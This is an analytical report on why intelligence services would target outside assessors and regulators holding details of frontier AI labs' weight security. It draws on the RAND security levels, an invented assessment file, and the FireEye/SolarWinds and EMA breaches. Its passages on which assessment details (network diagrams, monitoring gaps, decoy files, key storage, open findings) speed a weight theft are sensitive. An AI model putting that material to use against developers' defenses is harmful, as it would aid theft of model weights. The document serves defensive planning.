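# Security assessors and regulators as espionage targets when they hold details of AI labs' defenses

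## What a security assessor knows and why a spy would want it

A security assessor is an outside body, such as a testing firm, auditor, specialist evaluator or government agency, that examines how well an organization protects something valuable. For frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level, the valuable thing is often a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. To judge whether the weights are safe, an assessor has to learn how the network is laid out, who can reach the servers, where the encryption keys are kept and what activity the monitoring misses. Regulators, which have legal power to demand information from firms, may collect some of the same details. These details would help anyone planning to steal the weights, so a foreign intelligence service has a reason to attack the assessor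 or regulator as well as the developer.

### Why states want model weights

Training a frontier model costs far more than running a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the report's lead author pointed out that a thief also escapes the developer's controls. Nobody monitors what the thief asks the model, and further training can remove its built-in refusals. Nevo thought a stolen model might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried more about deliberate misuse, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after its developer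 releases a better one.

The stakes have risen since 2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect frontier models to become more valuable for automating AI research inside the lab than for selling access to customers. A state that copied such a model could use it to build a successor.

There is public evidence of demand for US AI technology. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on the large-scale "distillation" of American models, which means training one model on another's answers. It names six Chinese companies that extracted billions of tokens from US models, likely with their government's awareness.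 The companies used the models' ordinary interfaces and did not need the weights. The advisory is good evidence that Chinese firms want US models' capabilities, but it is no evidence that anyone has stolen weights.

### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report also introduced the scale that people in this field use to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should defeat. Outside testing begins at SL2, and testers receive more at higher levels.

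| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Testing that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Yearly reviews by the developer's own staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An elite outside team with the system design, the code and employee credentials |
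| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | An outside team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services; attempts to smuggle data out of the protected area |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A dedicated team searching for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break in, followed by a report of what worked. Testers who imitate a real attacker are called a red team.

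At SL5, weights not in production use stay on a completely isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it by any route. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and staff regularly check the equipment for drill holes and swapped cables. Protection must match US government requirements for Top Secret compartmented information. The developer also maintains eight independent layers of defense, each meant to hold if all the others fail. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

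The scale has since become a common reference point. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is turning the top level into a standard. Its members include decision-makers from AI labs, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The preliminary draft by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It calls for a network with no outside connections and, inside it, more restricted "weight enclaves". The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *AI Integrity* (2026) uses SL4 and SL5 in proposed standards against secret tampering with models.

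Estimates of developers' current security levels are informal. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 with some SL4 measures. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed a little lower, saying that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If either is right, a state-level attacker (an intelligence service or state-backed group with the money, skill and patience for long operations) might get through without an assessor's papers, though the papers would make the job faster and harder to detect. They should matter more as defenses improve, because SL4 measures include secrecy. A developer at that level treats details of its weight security as sensitive and hides some of its monitoring from most of its own staff.

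### An invented assessment file

An assessor who spends two months at a developer might produce a sixty-page file of a few megabytes. Limits on outgoing data help protect weights because weights run to terabytes, but they do little for a document that fits in an email. A later RAND report, which extends the security levels to algorithmic insights, makes the similar point that knowledge spread through documents, conversations and screens is harder to guard than weights on a central server.

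The file opens with a network diagram that marks the servers holding weights, their links to the office network and the points where suppliers connect. Without the diagram, an intruder would have to explore from the inside, which takes time and creates unusual activity. At SL4, any interaction outside well-understood patterns should raise an alert, so the diagram lowers the intruder's risk of detection by shortening the exploration.

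The assessor also has a list of the forty people with access to the weights, and their roles. Without it, a spy service trying to recruit or impersonate an insider would have to guess among thousands of employees, and anyone it wrongly approached might tell the security team. Even a short list is worth having. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of fifty employees with full access to the weights won't leak them, the chance that at least one will is still almost two in three.

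The key storage section of an assessor's report records where the encryption keys are, who can authorize their use and whether an emergency procedure exists for recovering them. Encrypted weights are useless without a key, so this information helps an attacker avoid stealing a file they can't decrypt.

The file also gives the developer's limit on outgoing data. RAND's example for SL4 is a hardware-enforced cap of 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate a full copy would take twenty years to leave, but RAND advises a wide margin because a compressed or partial copy might be enough. An attacker who knows the real limit can work out whether a slow theft could ever finish and drop a hopeless plan before spending money on it.

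A page on monitoring gaps lists the systems that send no logs and the hours when nobody reviews alerts. It also identifies the decoy files the security team has planted to catch intruders, which most employees are not supposed to know about. A spy would want this page almost entirely because it lowers the risk of being detected.

The last pages hold the findings, which are the assessor's conclusions about specific weaknesses and controls. One entry, dated March 3, describes outdated software on a backup server and gives June 30 as the deadline for repair. An attacker who read it would learn of the weakness without having to find it, and would know to use it before that date. RAND reports market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the vendor. An attacker who knew of a confirmed, unrepaired weakness in the right place might not need to buy one.

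The file contains no weights, and an attacker holding all of it would still have to break in.

### Four kinds of stolen material

Intruders at an assessor can take several things besides a file like this one, and reports of a "breach" often don't make clear which they took. The developer's next steps depend on what was taken.

The assessor's tools are the programs its red team uses to test many clients. Intruders stole such tools from the security firm FireEye in 2020. The tools are useful against many organizations, but they don't necessarily contain information about any one developer's defenses, and security teams elsewhere can learn to recognize them.

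Findings concern a particular developer, which can make them worthless by repairing the faults.

The assessor holds the design specifications, floor plans, staff lists and source code that the AI developer handed over for the assessment. These documents may be more complete than the assessor's summary of them. Repairing a fault does not make them less useful to a spy, because they stay accurate until the developer changes the building, the network or the staff they describe.

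Credentials and live connections into a developer's systems are the most urgent loss, because an intruder can use them at once. RAND notes that third-party auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, which an attacker could use to go further. It also cites the 2022 breach of the login provider Okta, in which a hacking group got in through one of Okta's vendors and then gained access to 366 companies. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach the company's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights. A developer can cancel stolen access quickly if it learns of the theft.

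### Aggregation, and how findings age

Aggregation is the gathering of many firms' secrets in one place. An assessor with five frontier developers as clients holds details of all five companies' defenses, so a spy needs one successful intrusion instead of five to get them. The spy can then compare the developers to see which is weakest and which suppliers they share.

The assessor's own security should therefore match that of its best-protected client. RAND asks for this in general terms at SL3, where any supplier that could reach sensitive material must have security commensurate with the developer's. This is hard to do in practice, because at SL4 the developer's security team alone has about 100 people, which is probably more than many testing firms could afford for their own security.

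Attackers already target stores of unrepaired flaws. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that capable attackers can break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to software makers, and so receive a continuous stream of new ones. Mozilla (2015), the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that an intruder had read 185 non-public entries in its bug-tracking system, 53 of them about severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 in the released browser by the time the intruder saw them, and thought the information about those 43 was probably useless for attacking Firefox users.

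When a hacker gained access to information about Firefox bugs, Mozilla had already repaired four-fifths of the severe ones, but ten remained open. Mozilla repaired two of these within a week and five more within 36 days. The other three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days, according to Help Net Security's *Hacker had access to sensitive info about Firefox bugs*. Attackers are known to have used one of the five repaired within 36 days, so even a short window was enough for an attack. An organization that has to take servers out of service to fix them may need longer than a browser maker, which can send a repair to all its users at once. A repair also protects only the systems where someone has installed it. RAND describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw for which a patch had existed for more than two years.

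Details of a developer's architecture stay useful to a spy far longer than details of a flaw that can be patched. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate their first draft on buildings, hardware and organizational capabilities because developers must plan these years ahead and cannot add them at short notice. A developer whose plans have leaked faces the same delay. It can patch a server in days, but it may have to keep using a data center for years after a foreign intelligence service has studied the layout.

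### Access against exposure

Interviews with managers and a reading of the written policies can support an attestation, a signed statement that a test took place or that the developer met a standard, but they cannot show that the defenses work. RAND therefore has the red team at SL3 receive almost any access or information it requests, and has testers check each independent layer of defense separately, counting one failed layer as a failure of the whole. At SL5, the developer maintains eight layers so that no single discovery exposes the weights, but a complete assessment describes all eight in one report.

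Existing rules address this problem but do not settle it. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues reproduces US government guidance that protection for assessment plans, evidence and documentation should match the classification of the system being tested. The draft adds provisions to that control on testing hardware for counterfeits and tampering, but it does not specify how assessors should store their papers.

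Much of the danger comes from the records an assessor keeps. Outside evaluators of AI models already work with several levels of access, and an assessor could in principle read everything while on the developer's premises and leave with only a conclusion. But without notes, the assessor cannot easily defend that conclusion if the developer disputes it, or check a year later that a repair has held. Whether an assessment is worth its risk depends partly on how much of this ability to defend and recheck findings the assessor can give up.

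## The theft of FireEye's testing tools in 2020

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers broke into FireEye, a California company whose customers paid it to test their defenses and investigate break-ins. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the company ran more than 600 red team exercises a year and responded to over 1,000 breaches in 2020. Few assessors are likely to have known about so many organizations' weaknesses. FireEye and its executives also described the intrusion publicly in some detail, so it is possible to follow how a state attacked an assessor.

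### Entry through a software update

The intruders began with one of FireEye's suppliers, the Texas company SolarWinds. Its Orion program monitors computer networks and has extensive access to the systems on them. In October 2019 the intruders slipped harmless code into Orion's build process, the automated step that turns source code into finished software, to check that their changes would reach customers. They spent the next four to five months designing a backdoor. SolarWinds unknowingly signed and posted updates containing the backdoor between March and May 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The signatures were genuine, so customers who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

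The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks after installation, which made it harder for defenders to connect strange traffic with the update. It disguised its messages as Orion's, and it looked for security products and disabled some of them. More than 17,000 organizations downloaded the backdoor, but the intruders used it against only about 100 companies, including FireEye, and nine federal agencies. Mandia told the senators that the intruders first stole the keys and tokens that the company's network used to recognize its users, so that they could log in as employees.

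The intruders had been inside FireEye's systems for several months before the company noticed, though Mandia did not give an exact date of entry. He said they were active only occasionally, perhaps for three hours one day and then not again for a week, because they had dozens of other victims.

### Discovery and disclosure

In late November 2020, FireEye's staff investigated an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two House committees that such registrations are common whenever a popular new phone comes out. The staff followed up anyway and learned that the employee had not registered a new device. An intruder had enrolled the phone and could use it to pass the second of the two checks protecting the company's network. More than 100 employees then worked on the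 investigation almost around the clock for weeks.

FireEye announced the theft on December 8 in a blog post and a stock-market filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces. The company blamed "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities" but did not name it. Its lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to disclose at that point, and it had already warned its government customers. The announcement sent the shares down 8 percent in after-hours trading, according to DW's *FireEye says it was breached by state-backed hackers* (2020).

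FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. After exhausting their other leads, its investigators turned to a SolarWinds server, which held the earliest trace of the break-in. They searched through 3,500 executable files and more than a million lines of machine-level code in the Orion update and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its discovery the next day. Nobody else, including the US government, had publicly identified the campaign before then. Mandia thought someone would have uncovered it eventually.

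Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the committee that the company's federal contracts prohibited it from telling one agency about an attack on another, so Microsoft had to ask each agency to pass on the news itself. An assessor bound by similar terms might be unable to warn one AI developer that the same intruder had targeted another.

In February 2021 Mandia said the evidence was most consistent with Russian espionage and did not fit China, North Korea or Iran well. According to CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*, the company relied partly on the intruders' careful data collection and their searches for specific keywords. CrowdStrike, a rival firm that SolarWinds had hired to investigate, could not corroborate the Russian link but had no information contradicting it. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities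 by the Russian Government*, published on April 15, 2021, formally attributed the SolarWinds campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. US intelligence agencies had high confidence in that conclusion.

### A route to other assessors

Krebs on Security (2020) reported in the week of the discovery that SolarWinds listed the five largest US accounting firms as customers, although it was unclear how many of the listed customers used Orion. Accounting firms of that size also audit clients' computer security. FireEye found consulting companies among the campaign's victims.

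Smith told the senators that 82 percent of the 60 victims Microsoft had identified were outside government, and he suggested two reasons. An accounting firm, consultancy or think tank working for an agency might have a password to the agency's network but weaker security than the agency. The intruders probably also wanted to learn what technology companies knew about them and their methods.

Both motives would apply to an assessor of AI developers. Its red team may hold working credentials for a developer's network, and its notes describe which attacks the developer's monitoring would catch. CrowdStrike's chief executive added that spies often find emails at one victim that lead them to the next. They also store and index what they collect so they can search it again when they receive a new target. An intelligence service that stole an assessor's correspondence for some other purpose could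 search it years later for the name of an AI company.

### What the intruders took

FireEye confirmed losing only its testing tools, one of the kinds of material that an assessor holds. FireEye (2020) described a collection built over more than 15 years, ranging from simple scripts that automate reconnaissance to entire frameworks for running an attack. The company had already released many of the tools publicly. Others were public programs that its staff had altered to evade basic detection, and the company had written some from scratch. None exploited a zero-day, and FireEye did not expect the theft to improve the attacker's abilities much.

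Outside researchers were puzzled that a state would bother to steal the tools. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, noted that some of the tools seemed to build on Cobalt Strike, a well-known attack framework that existing security products could already detect. It also pointed out that state-backed intruders usually go after valuable data.

FireEye reported on December 8 that the intruders had "primarily sought information related to certain government customers". Mandia told the Senate committee that the intruders ran keyword searches and targeted specific people, mostly employees who worked with the government. Once they had valid credentials, they went to FireEye's Office 365 accounts, looking for emails and documents.

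It remains unclear whether the attackers found any client's test results. In its December filing, FireEye said it had so far seen no evidence of theft from the "primary systems" where it stored customer information from consulting and incident response work. That assurance covered only those systems, and copies of findings can easily end up elsewhere because testers send drafts to colleagues and discuss weaknesses with clients by email. FireEye also promised to contact customers directly if it discovered that their information had been taken, so it could have found such a theft later and dealt with it privately. In his written testimony in February, Mandia described the stolen tools but did not return to the question of customer records.

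The theft of client findings is unproven, and FireEye's statement gives some reason to think that the main store of them was not stolen. An AI developer in the position of a FireEye customer would still have needed a list of every document about its defenses that the intruders could have opened, including attachments in the testers' mailboxes.

### Detection rules for stolen tools

FireEye responded to the theft by helping others detect the stolen tools. It published more than 300 countermeasures with its announcement and had published more than 500 by February. Most organizations could use them without buying anything from FireEye, because they worked with free, widely used security programs such as Yara, which searches files for telltale patterns, and Snort, which does the same for network traffic. FireEye also listed the known software flaws that the tools exploited, so that organizations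 could patch them.

The US Department of Homeland Security added FireEye's countermeasures to its own products. In its alert *FireEye Security Incident*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised organizations to look for vulnerable software, update it and require two-factor authentication for remote access. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, thought FireEye's quick and open disclosure would do much to limit the harm, according to the Washington Examiner's *FireEye cybersecurity firm’s ‘Red Team’ tools hacked in ‘state-sponsored attack’*.

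There is no public sign that anyone used the stolen tools in the months that followed. FireEye had seen no such use when it announced the theft, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of any. On February 26, 2021, eleven weeks after the announcement, Mandia repeated that his company had seen no evidence of use. This is encouraging, but it covers a short period, and a careful spy service could have rewritten the tools to evade the published detection rules or decided they were no longer worth using. In either case, publishing the rules would have delayed the thief or deprived it of part of what it had stolen.

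Publishing detection rules works against a stolen tool because the thief has to run the tool on someone else's computer, where defenders can use those rules to spot it. But a spy can read a stolen report without touching the client's network. For example, a report might say that one of an AI developer's servers sends no logs to the security team. The assessor can't publish a rule that detects someone reading this, and publishing the weakness would reveal it to every other attacker.

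FireEye could write rules to detect its stolen tools within days and give them to everyone. An assessor whose reports leak can only warn its clients and rely on each developer to change what the reports describe. Some will be slow, and changing something like a data center's layout can take years.

### The NSA tools released by the Shadow Brokers

Stolen tools can do far more damage than FireEye's appear to have done. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA) online. Nobody has publicly established who the group was. The Washington Examiner dates the theft to 2013, while the New York Times, quoted in Schneier on Security's *FireEye Hacked*, dates it to 2016. According to the Times, North Korea and Russia later used the tools to attack government agencies, hospitals and large companies, at a cost of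 more than $10 billion.

The NSA's collection included exploits for flaws that software makers had not known about while the agency was using them. The best known, EternalBlue, worked against Microsoft Windows. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool, but many organizations had not installed it when two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, used EternalBlue to spread that May and June. NotPetya first reached its victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, much as the SolarWinds backdoor later reached FireEye. Smith told the Senate committee that NotPetya damaged 10 percent of Ukraine's computers and stopped cash machines and card payments.

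Two differences probably explain most of why the cases turned out differently. FireEye's tools relied on flaws that organizations could already have patched, and FireEye published its countermeasures before anyone had released the tools, whereas the Shadow Brokers released theirs to every attacker at once.

Future assessors of AI developers may resemble the NSA more than FireEye in this respect. The notes of RAND's dedicated SL5 team are a collection of zero-days until software makers patch the flaws the team finds and customers install the patches. If the flaws are in widely used products, a thief could use them to attack many organizations besides the AI developer.

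### Whether any assessor could be breached

Senator Mark Warner said of the theft that "even the most sophisticated companies are vulnerable to cyber-attacks". One could easily conclude that no assessor can keep a secret from a state, since a small firm that tests AI developers is unlikely to be better protected than FireEye was.

Microsoft's engineers estimated that at least 1,000 skilled people had worked on the SolarWinds campaign, the same team size that the draft SL5 standard assumes for an attacker. Mandia argued that the country should not expect companies to defend themselves against the SVR. Avoiding SolarWinds software would not have been enough, because about 30 percent of the victims did not use it. The intruders got into some of these victims by trying passwords that had leaked from other companies.

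However, almost all the organizations that downloaded the backdoor escaped a deeper intrusion. Most were of no interest to the SVR, but an assessor of AI developers could not count on that. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, is a more useful example. According to Senator Ron Wyden, it had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not reach the people controlling it. SolarWinds' chief executive confirmed at the hearing that Orion did not need the internet to do its ordinary work.

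Wyden wanted the witnesses to agree that properly configured firewalls would have helped other agencies in the same way. Mandia was doubtful, and said that no firewall had ever stopped one of FireEye's red teams. Both men may be right, since a firewall has to let some traffic through and an intruder can imitate that traffic, which isn't possible with a disconnected machine. FireEye could not have worked entirely offline, because it had to respond to customers' emergencies over their networks. An assessor writing up a finding about the security of model weights has less need of a connection and could use an isolated computer.

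Witnesses also disagreed about how exceptional the attack was. FireEye stressed that it had never seen this combination of techniques. CrowdStrike's chief executive, Kurtz (2021), in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, described the campaign as a mix of methods his company had seen attackers use for years. Smith listed five familiar precautions, including two-factor authentication and giving each employee only the access the job requires, and said that an organization following all five would probably have suffered almost no damage. His estimate may be too hopeful, since his company sells products for several of these precautions and the intruders got past FireEye's two-factor authentication. Limits on access would still have hindered an intruder who was logging in as one employee after another, because each stolen password would give access only to the client files that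 employee was allowed to open.

The case therefore gives an AI developer good reason to assume that a determined state can get into an assessor's office network. Whether the state would find the developer's secrets there depends on what the assessor keeps on that network and who can access it.

FireEye was also unusually well placed to notice the intrusion. It had investigators available, its own detection software was already running, and somebody checked an alert that could easily have been caused by a new phone. Most of the other victims learned of their intrusions only when the police or a business partner told them. A testing firm with thirty employees might have closed the same alert and let an intruder read its mail for months, so an assessor's statement that it has never had a breach should give an AI developer little reassurance.

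## The European Medicines Agency breach of 2020

On December 9, 2020, the day after FireEye announced the theft of its tools, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported a cyberattack on its systems. EMA evaluates medicines for the European Union and was then reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines. The attackers took companies' confidential documents, and some of these were on the internet within a month. Nobody has shown that FireEye's intruders took a client's test results.

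### Why the agency held the companies' documents

Companies that want the EMA's approval for a medicine must send it data from clinical trials and laboratory tests. *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020) reports that the agency was due to decide on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine by December 29 and on Moderna's by January 12. It was also reviewing vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, so a single intrusion could expose data from several competitors.

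The intruders opened documents from the Pfizer-BioNTech submission on an EMA server but did not breach either company's own systems, according to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020). Mezher (2021) reported in *Cyberattack* that Moderna also acknowledged that the intruders had reached documents related to its submission.

Spies had been trying for months to hack vaccine developers directly. In July 2020 Britain accused Kremlin-linked hackers of targeting laboratories working on vaccines, and vaccine companies on several continents reported attempts. Hacking the regulator was another way to get the same material. A company can strengthen its own network in response to such attacks, but it has little say over the regulator's. An AI developer that distrusted a testing firm could switch to another, but a vaccine maker had to give EMA its documents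 or give up the EU market.

Spies had targeted inspection bodies before. Kemp and Hennop recall that in 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four alleged Russian intelligence agents over an attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The agents had allegedly parked a car containing their equipment at the hotel next door.

### What the agency disclosed

In its first statement, EMA confirmed the attack but gave no details. The next day its executive director, Emer Cooke, told a European Parliament committee that the attack had taken place "over the last couple of weeks" and would not delay the vaccines, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack ‘Won’t Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline’: EMA*. EMA then published two short updates, saying first that the intruders had accessed a limited number of documents belonging to third parties, and later that it had hired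 an outside security company.

In its third update, on December 22, EMA said that the breach affected only one IT application and that the intruders had mainly wanted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. It had told the companies it knew were affected and promised to notify any others it identified.

On January 12, 2021, EMA announced that some of the companies' documents had appeared online. Three days later, it said that the leak included confidential internal emails from November about evaluating the vaccines, and that the perpetrators had manipulated some of them in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. In its sixth update, on January 25, EMA clarified that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, taken screenshots from several mailboxes and added titles.

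A single application can give access to a great deal of information, so the assurance that only one was breached offered limited comfort. The published material included emails from EMA's senior managers, confidential reports by its scientists, and presentations from Pfizer and BioNTech.

The agency took months to work out exactly what the intruders had seen. Nolte (2021) told drug companies in a June 30, 2021 presentation, *Update on cyberattack*, that EMA had a full overview of the documents accessed and had informed every company concerned. EMA, the EU's computer emergency team, the Dutch police and the outside security company had checked the access logs. Staff then had to go through each document for trade secrets and personal data. The agency held its closing meeting with the affected companies on May 7, five months after it disclosed the attack. An AI developer could not wait that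 long to learn which of its weaknesses a spy had read about, so it would have to assume at first that the intruders had seen everything the regulator held.

Nolte also said that the criminal investigation was continuing. No arrest, charge or official conclusion appears to have become public since.

### Press accounts of the method and the culprits

EMA did not explain how the intruders got in or name a suspect in any of its updates. Public information on both comes mostly from journalists' unnamed sources.

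The agency discovered the break-in through logins to a staff member's account at unusual times, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). The intruders had somehow bypassed the account's two-step verification. A source told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the intruders were interested in the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research.

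In March 2021 the newspaper De Volkskrant offered an explanation of the bypass. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in a case collection run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, summarizes it. The intruders sent selected employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues and installed malware. The malware let the intruders read the agency's email traffic, where they found a compressed file containing an enrollment token for a new user. Such a token links an employee's phone to the account so the phone can generate login codes. The intruders used it to link their own device, then hid their internet addresses and logged in unnoticed for more than a month.

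FireEye's intruders had also enrolled their own phone. As far as is known, the intruders did not have to break the login codes in either case. An assessor can make this method harder by handing over enrollment tokens in person and asking the employee to confirm every new device.

The CCDCOE entry is second-hand and appears to contain at least one mistake. It places EMA's warning to Pfizer and BioNTech after the leak, but BioNTech's statement shows that EMA had told it about the breach by December 9, three weeks before the documents appeared.

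Reuters (2021) reported that De Volkskrant's sources blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies. According to Gizmodo's account of De Volkskrant's article, the Chinese intrusion came in the first half of 2020, through a German university, and the Russians followed later that year. The Russians reportedly wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and in what quantities, according to Engadget. Russia was selling its own vaccine, so this information would have been commercially useful.

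These claims are plausible but less certain than the attribution of the SolarWinds campaign to the SVR. EMA had not named a culprit when De Volkskrant published its article. The length of the intrusion is also uncertain. Cooke's first description suggested about two weeks, and De Volkskrant's sources said more than a month. A report covered by NL Times in February 2025 put the Russians' access at four months. A developer whose assessor has just discovered a breach should treat the first estimate of its length as a minimum.

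European institutions are still under attack. In March 2026, hackers reportedly stole about 92 gigabytes of data from the European Commission's Europa.eu platform, and a commissioner said hostile countries were targeting the Commission in particular (Eunews, 2026). In October, the Commission detected an AI-assisted attack that exposed names and email addresses from its EU Academy training site (Kovacs, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, 2026). Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) described an attack still under way in late November. A list of trainees is far less sensitive than a company's security file, but the Commission also supervises AI developers under the EU's AI Act.

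### Real emails under a false title

The leak first appeared on an underground forum on December 30, 2020, under the title "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!" The Italian security company Yarix found it there, according to SecurityWeek's *EU Regulator*. Anonymous senders also emailed copies to journalists and academics around the world.

Some of the emails described a real problem. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal The BMJ, reviewed the documents. An email of November 23 reported that about 78 percent of the mRNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, was intact in the clinical trial batches, but only 55 percent in the planned commercial batches. EMA's scientists did not yet know what this meant for safety or effectiveness, and the agency raised two "major objections" with Pfizer. Two days later, another email reported that the latest batches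 were back at around 70 to 75 percent. EMA authorized the vaccine on December 21 and told The BMJ that further information from the manufacturer had settled the matter.

A reader who saw only the first email, under a title about fraud, would have been misled even though every word of the email was genuine. The emails also suggested that the European Commission had pressed EMA to approve the vaccine quickly. The investigative site Follow the Money examined the roughly 900 leaked pages but could not tell from them whether the pressure had changed the timetable or whether any of the scientists' questions had gone unanswered.

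EMA made the rumors harder to dispel by saying little. It refused to show journalists what the leakers had altered, citing the police investigation, and Follow the Money found its answers inconsistent. This account comes from *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, a Dutch Ministry of Health note by a government analyst. The analyst thought the leak had not yet undermined Dutch trust in vaccines. Conspiracy theorists shared the story eagerly but soon moved on, and willingness to be vaccinated was rising. The note covers one country in the first weeks after the leak. The analyst warned that the thieves had published only part of what they held and might release more at a damaging moment, such as the approval of the next vaccine.

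### What an altered security report could do

A thief who obtained the sixty-page assessment file imagined earlier could use it against the AI developer by adding one sentence. The genuine file says a backup server runs outdated software. The altered copy might add that the server holds a full set of model weights and that someone outside the company has already copied them. The network diagram, names and dates would still be correct, and employees who recognized them might believe the added sentence too.

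Customers could leave and a government could suspend a contract before anyone had checked the claim. There is some evidence that false stories can drive customers away. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (February 2025)* (2025) describes a simulated campaign of AI-driven disinformation about British banks, in which 60.8 percent of the people exposed considered moving their money. Fewer would probably have done so, and a business that has built its products on a particular model can't switch as easily as a bank customer. Unless the developer's security team could quickly rule the claim out, it would have to search for a theft that never happened while the real fault on the backup server went unrepaired.

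The same leak could discredit the assessor. Testers and developers often argue about how serious a finding is. An email in which a tester agrees to lower a rating looks like collusion if the leaker leaves out the evidence that changed the tester's mind.

The developer would find a leak containing altered pages even harder to answer than EMA did. It could prove a page false by publishing the real one, but that would publicly reveal details of its defenses. Denying only that page would in effect confirm the others.

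An intruder could also alter a report without publishing it. If the intruder changed the backup server's entry from "open" to "repaired" before the file reached the developer, the developer would leave the weakness in place, and its own records would list it as repaired.

### Signed originals

Digital signatures would protect fairly well against this last kind of tampering. The assessor uses a secret key to compute a short code from the finished report. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the report has not changed since the assessor signed it, because altering even one character makes the check fail. The developer would run this check before acting on a report and would notice the changed entry.

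Signatures do less against a public leak, because the leaker can publish screenshots, as EMA's did, and a screenshot carries no signature to check. The assessor could prepare for this by depositing a fingerprint of each signed report, a short code calculated from the text, with an outside body that records the date. If a doctored version appeared, the assessor could show the original to a trusted referee, such as a judge or an official with a security clearance, instead of publishing it. The referee would use the fingerprint to confirm that the original predated the leak, compare the two versions, and announce only that they differed, because spies could use a list of the false pages to identify the genuine ones.

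Anyone who steals a signed report can prove to a buyer or a newspaper that it is real. The assessor can reduce this risk by storing signatures apart from the reports. It can also mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, so that a thief can't use the fingerprint to authenticate a stolen copy.

The signing key also needs protection, ideally on a device that never connects to the office network. Even then, a signature only shows that nobody changed the file after signing. SolarWinds signed updates that already contained the backdoor, and an assessor could likewise sign a report that an intruder had edited in draft. To catch such edits, the assessor's testers would have to compare the final text with their notes before it is signed.

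None of this would have exposed the main deception at EMA, because the emails were authentic, and signatures on them would have made the leak more convincing. The agency's best answer was that it had already published its scientific assessments of both vaccines, so anyone could see what it had concluded after the worried emails of November. But EMA and other regulators refused to tell The BMJ what percentage of intact mRNA they required, saying the figure was commercially confidential, and the journal said it remained unclear how EMA's concerns had been satisfied.

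An AI developer's assessor could publish much less than EMA did. It might issue a signed, dated attestation once the repairs are finished, stating how many serious problems it found and how many the developer has fixed. If someone then leaked an alarming email from the middle of the assessment, the public could at least compare it with the final result.

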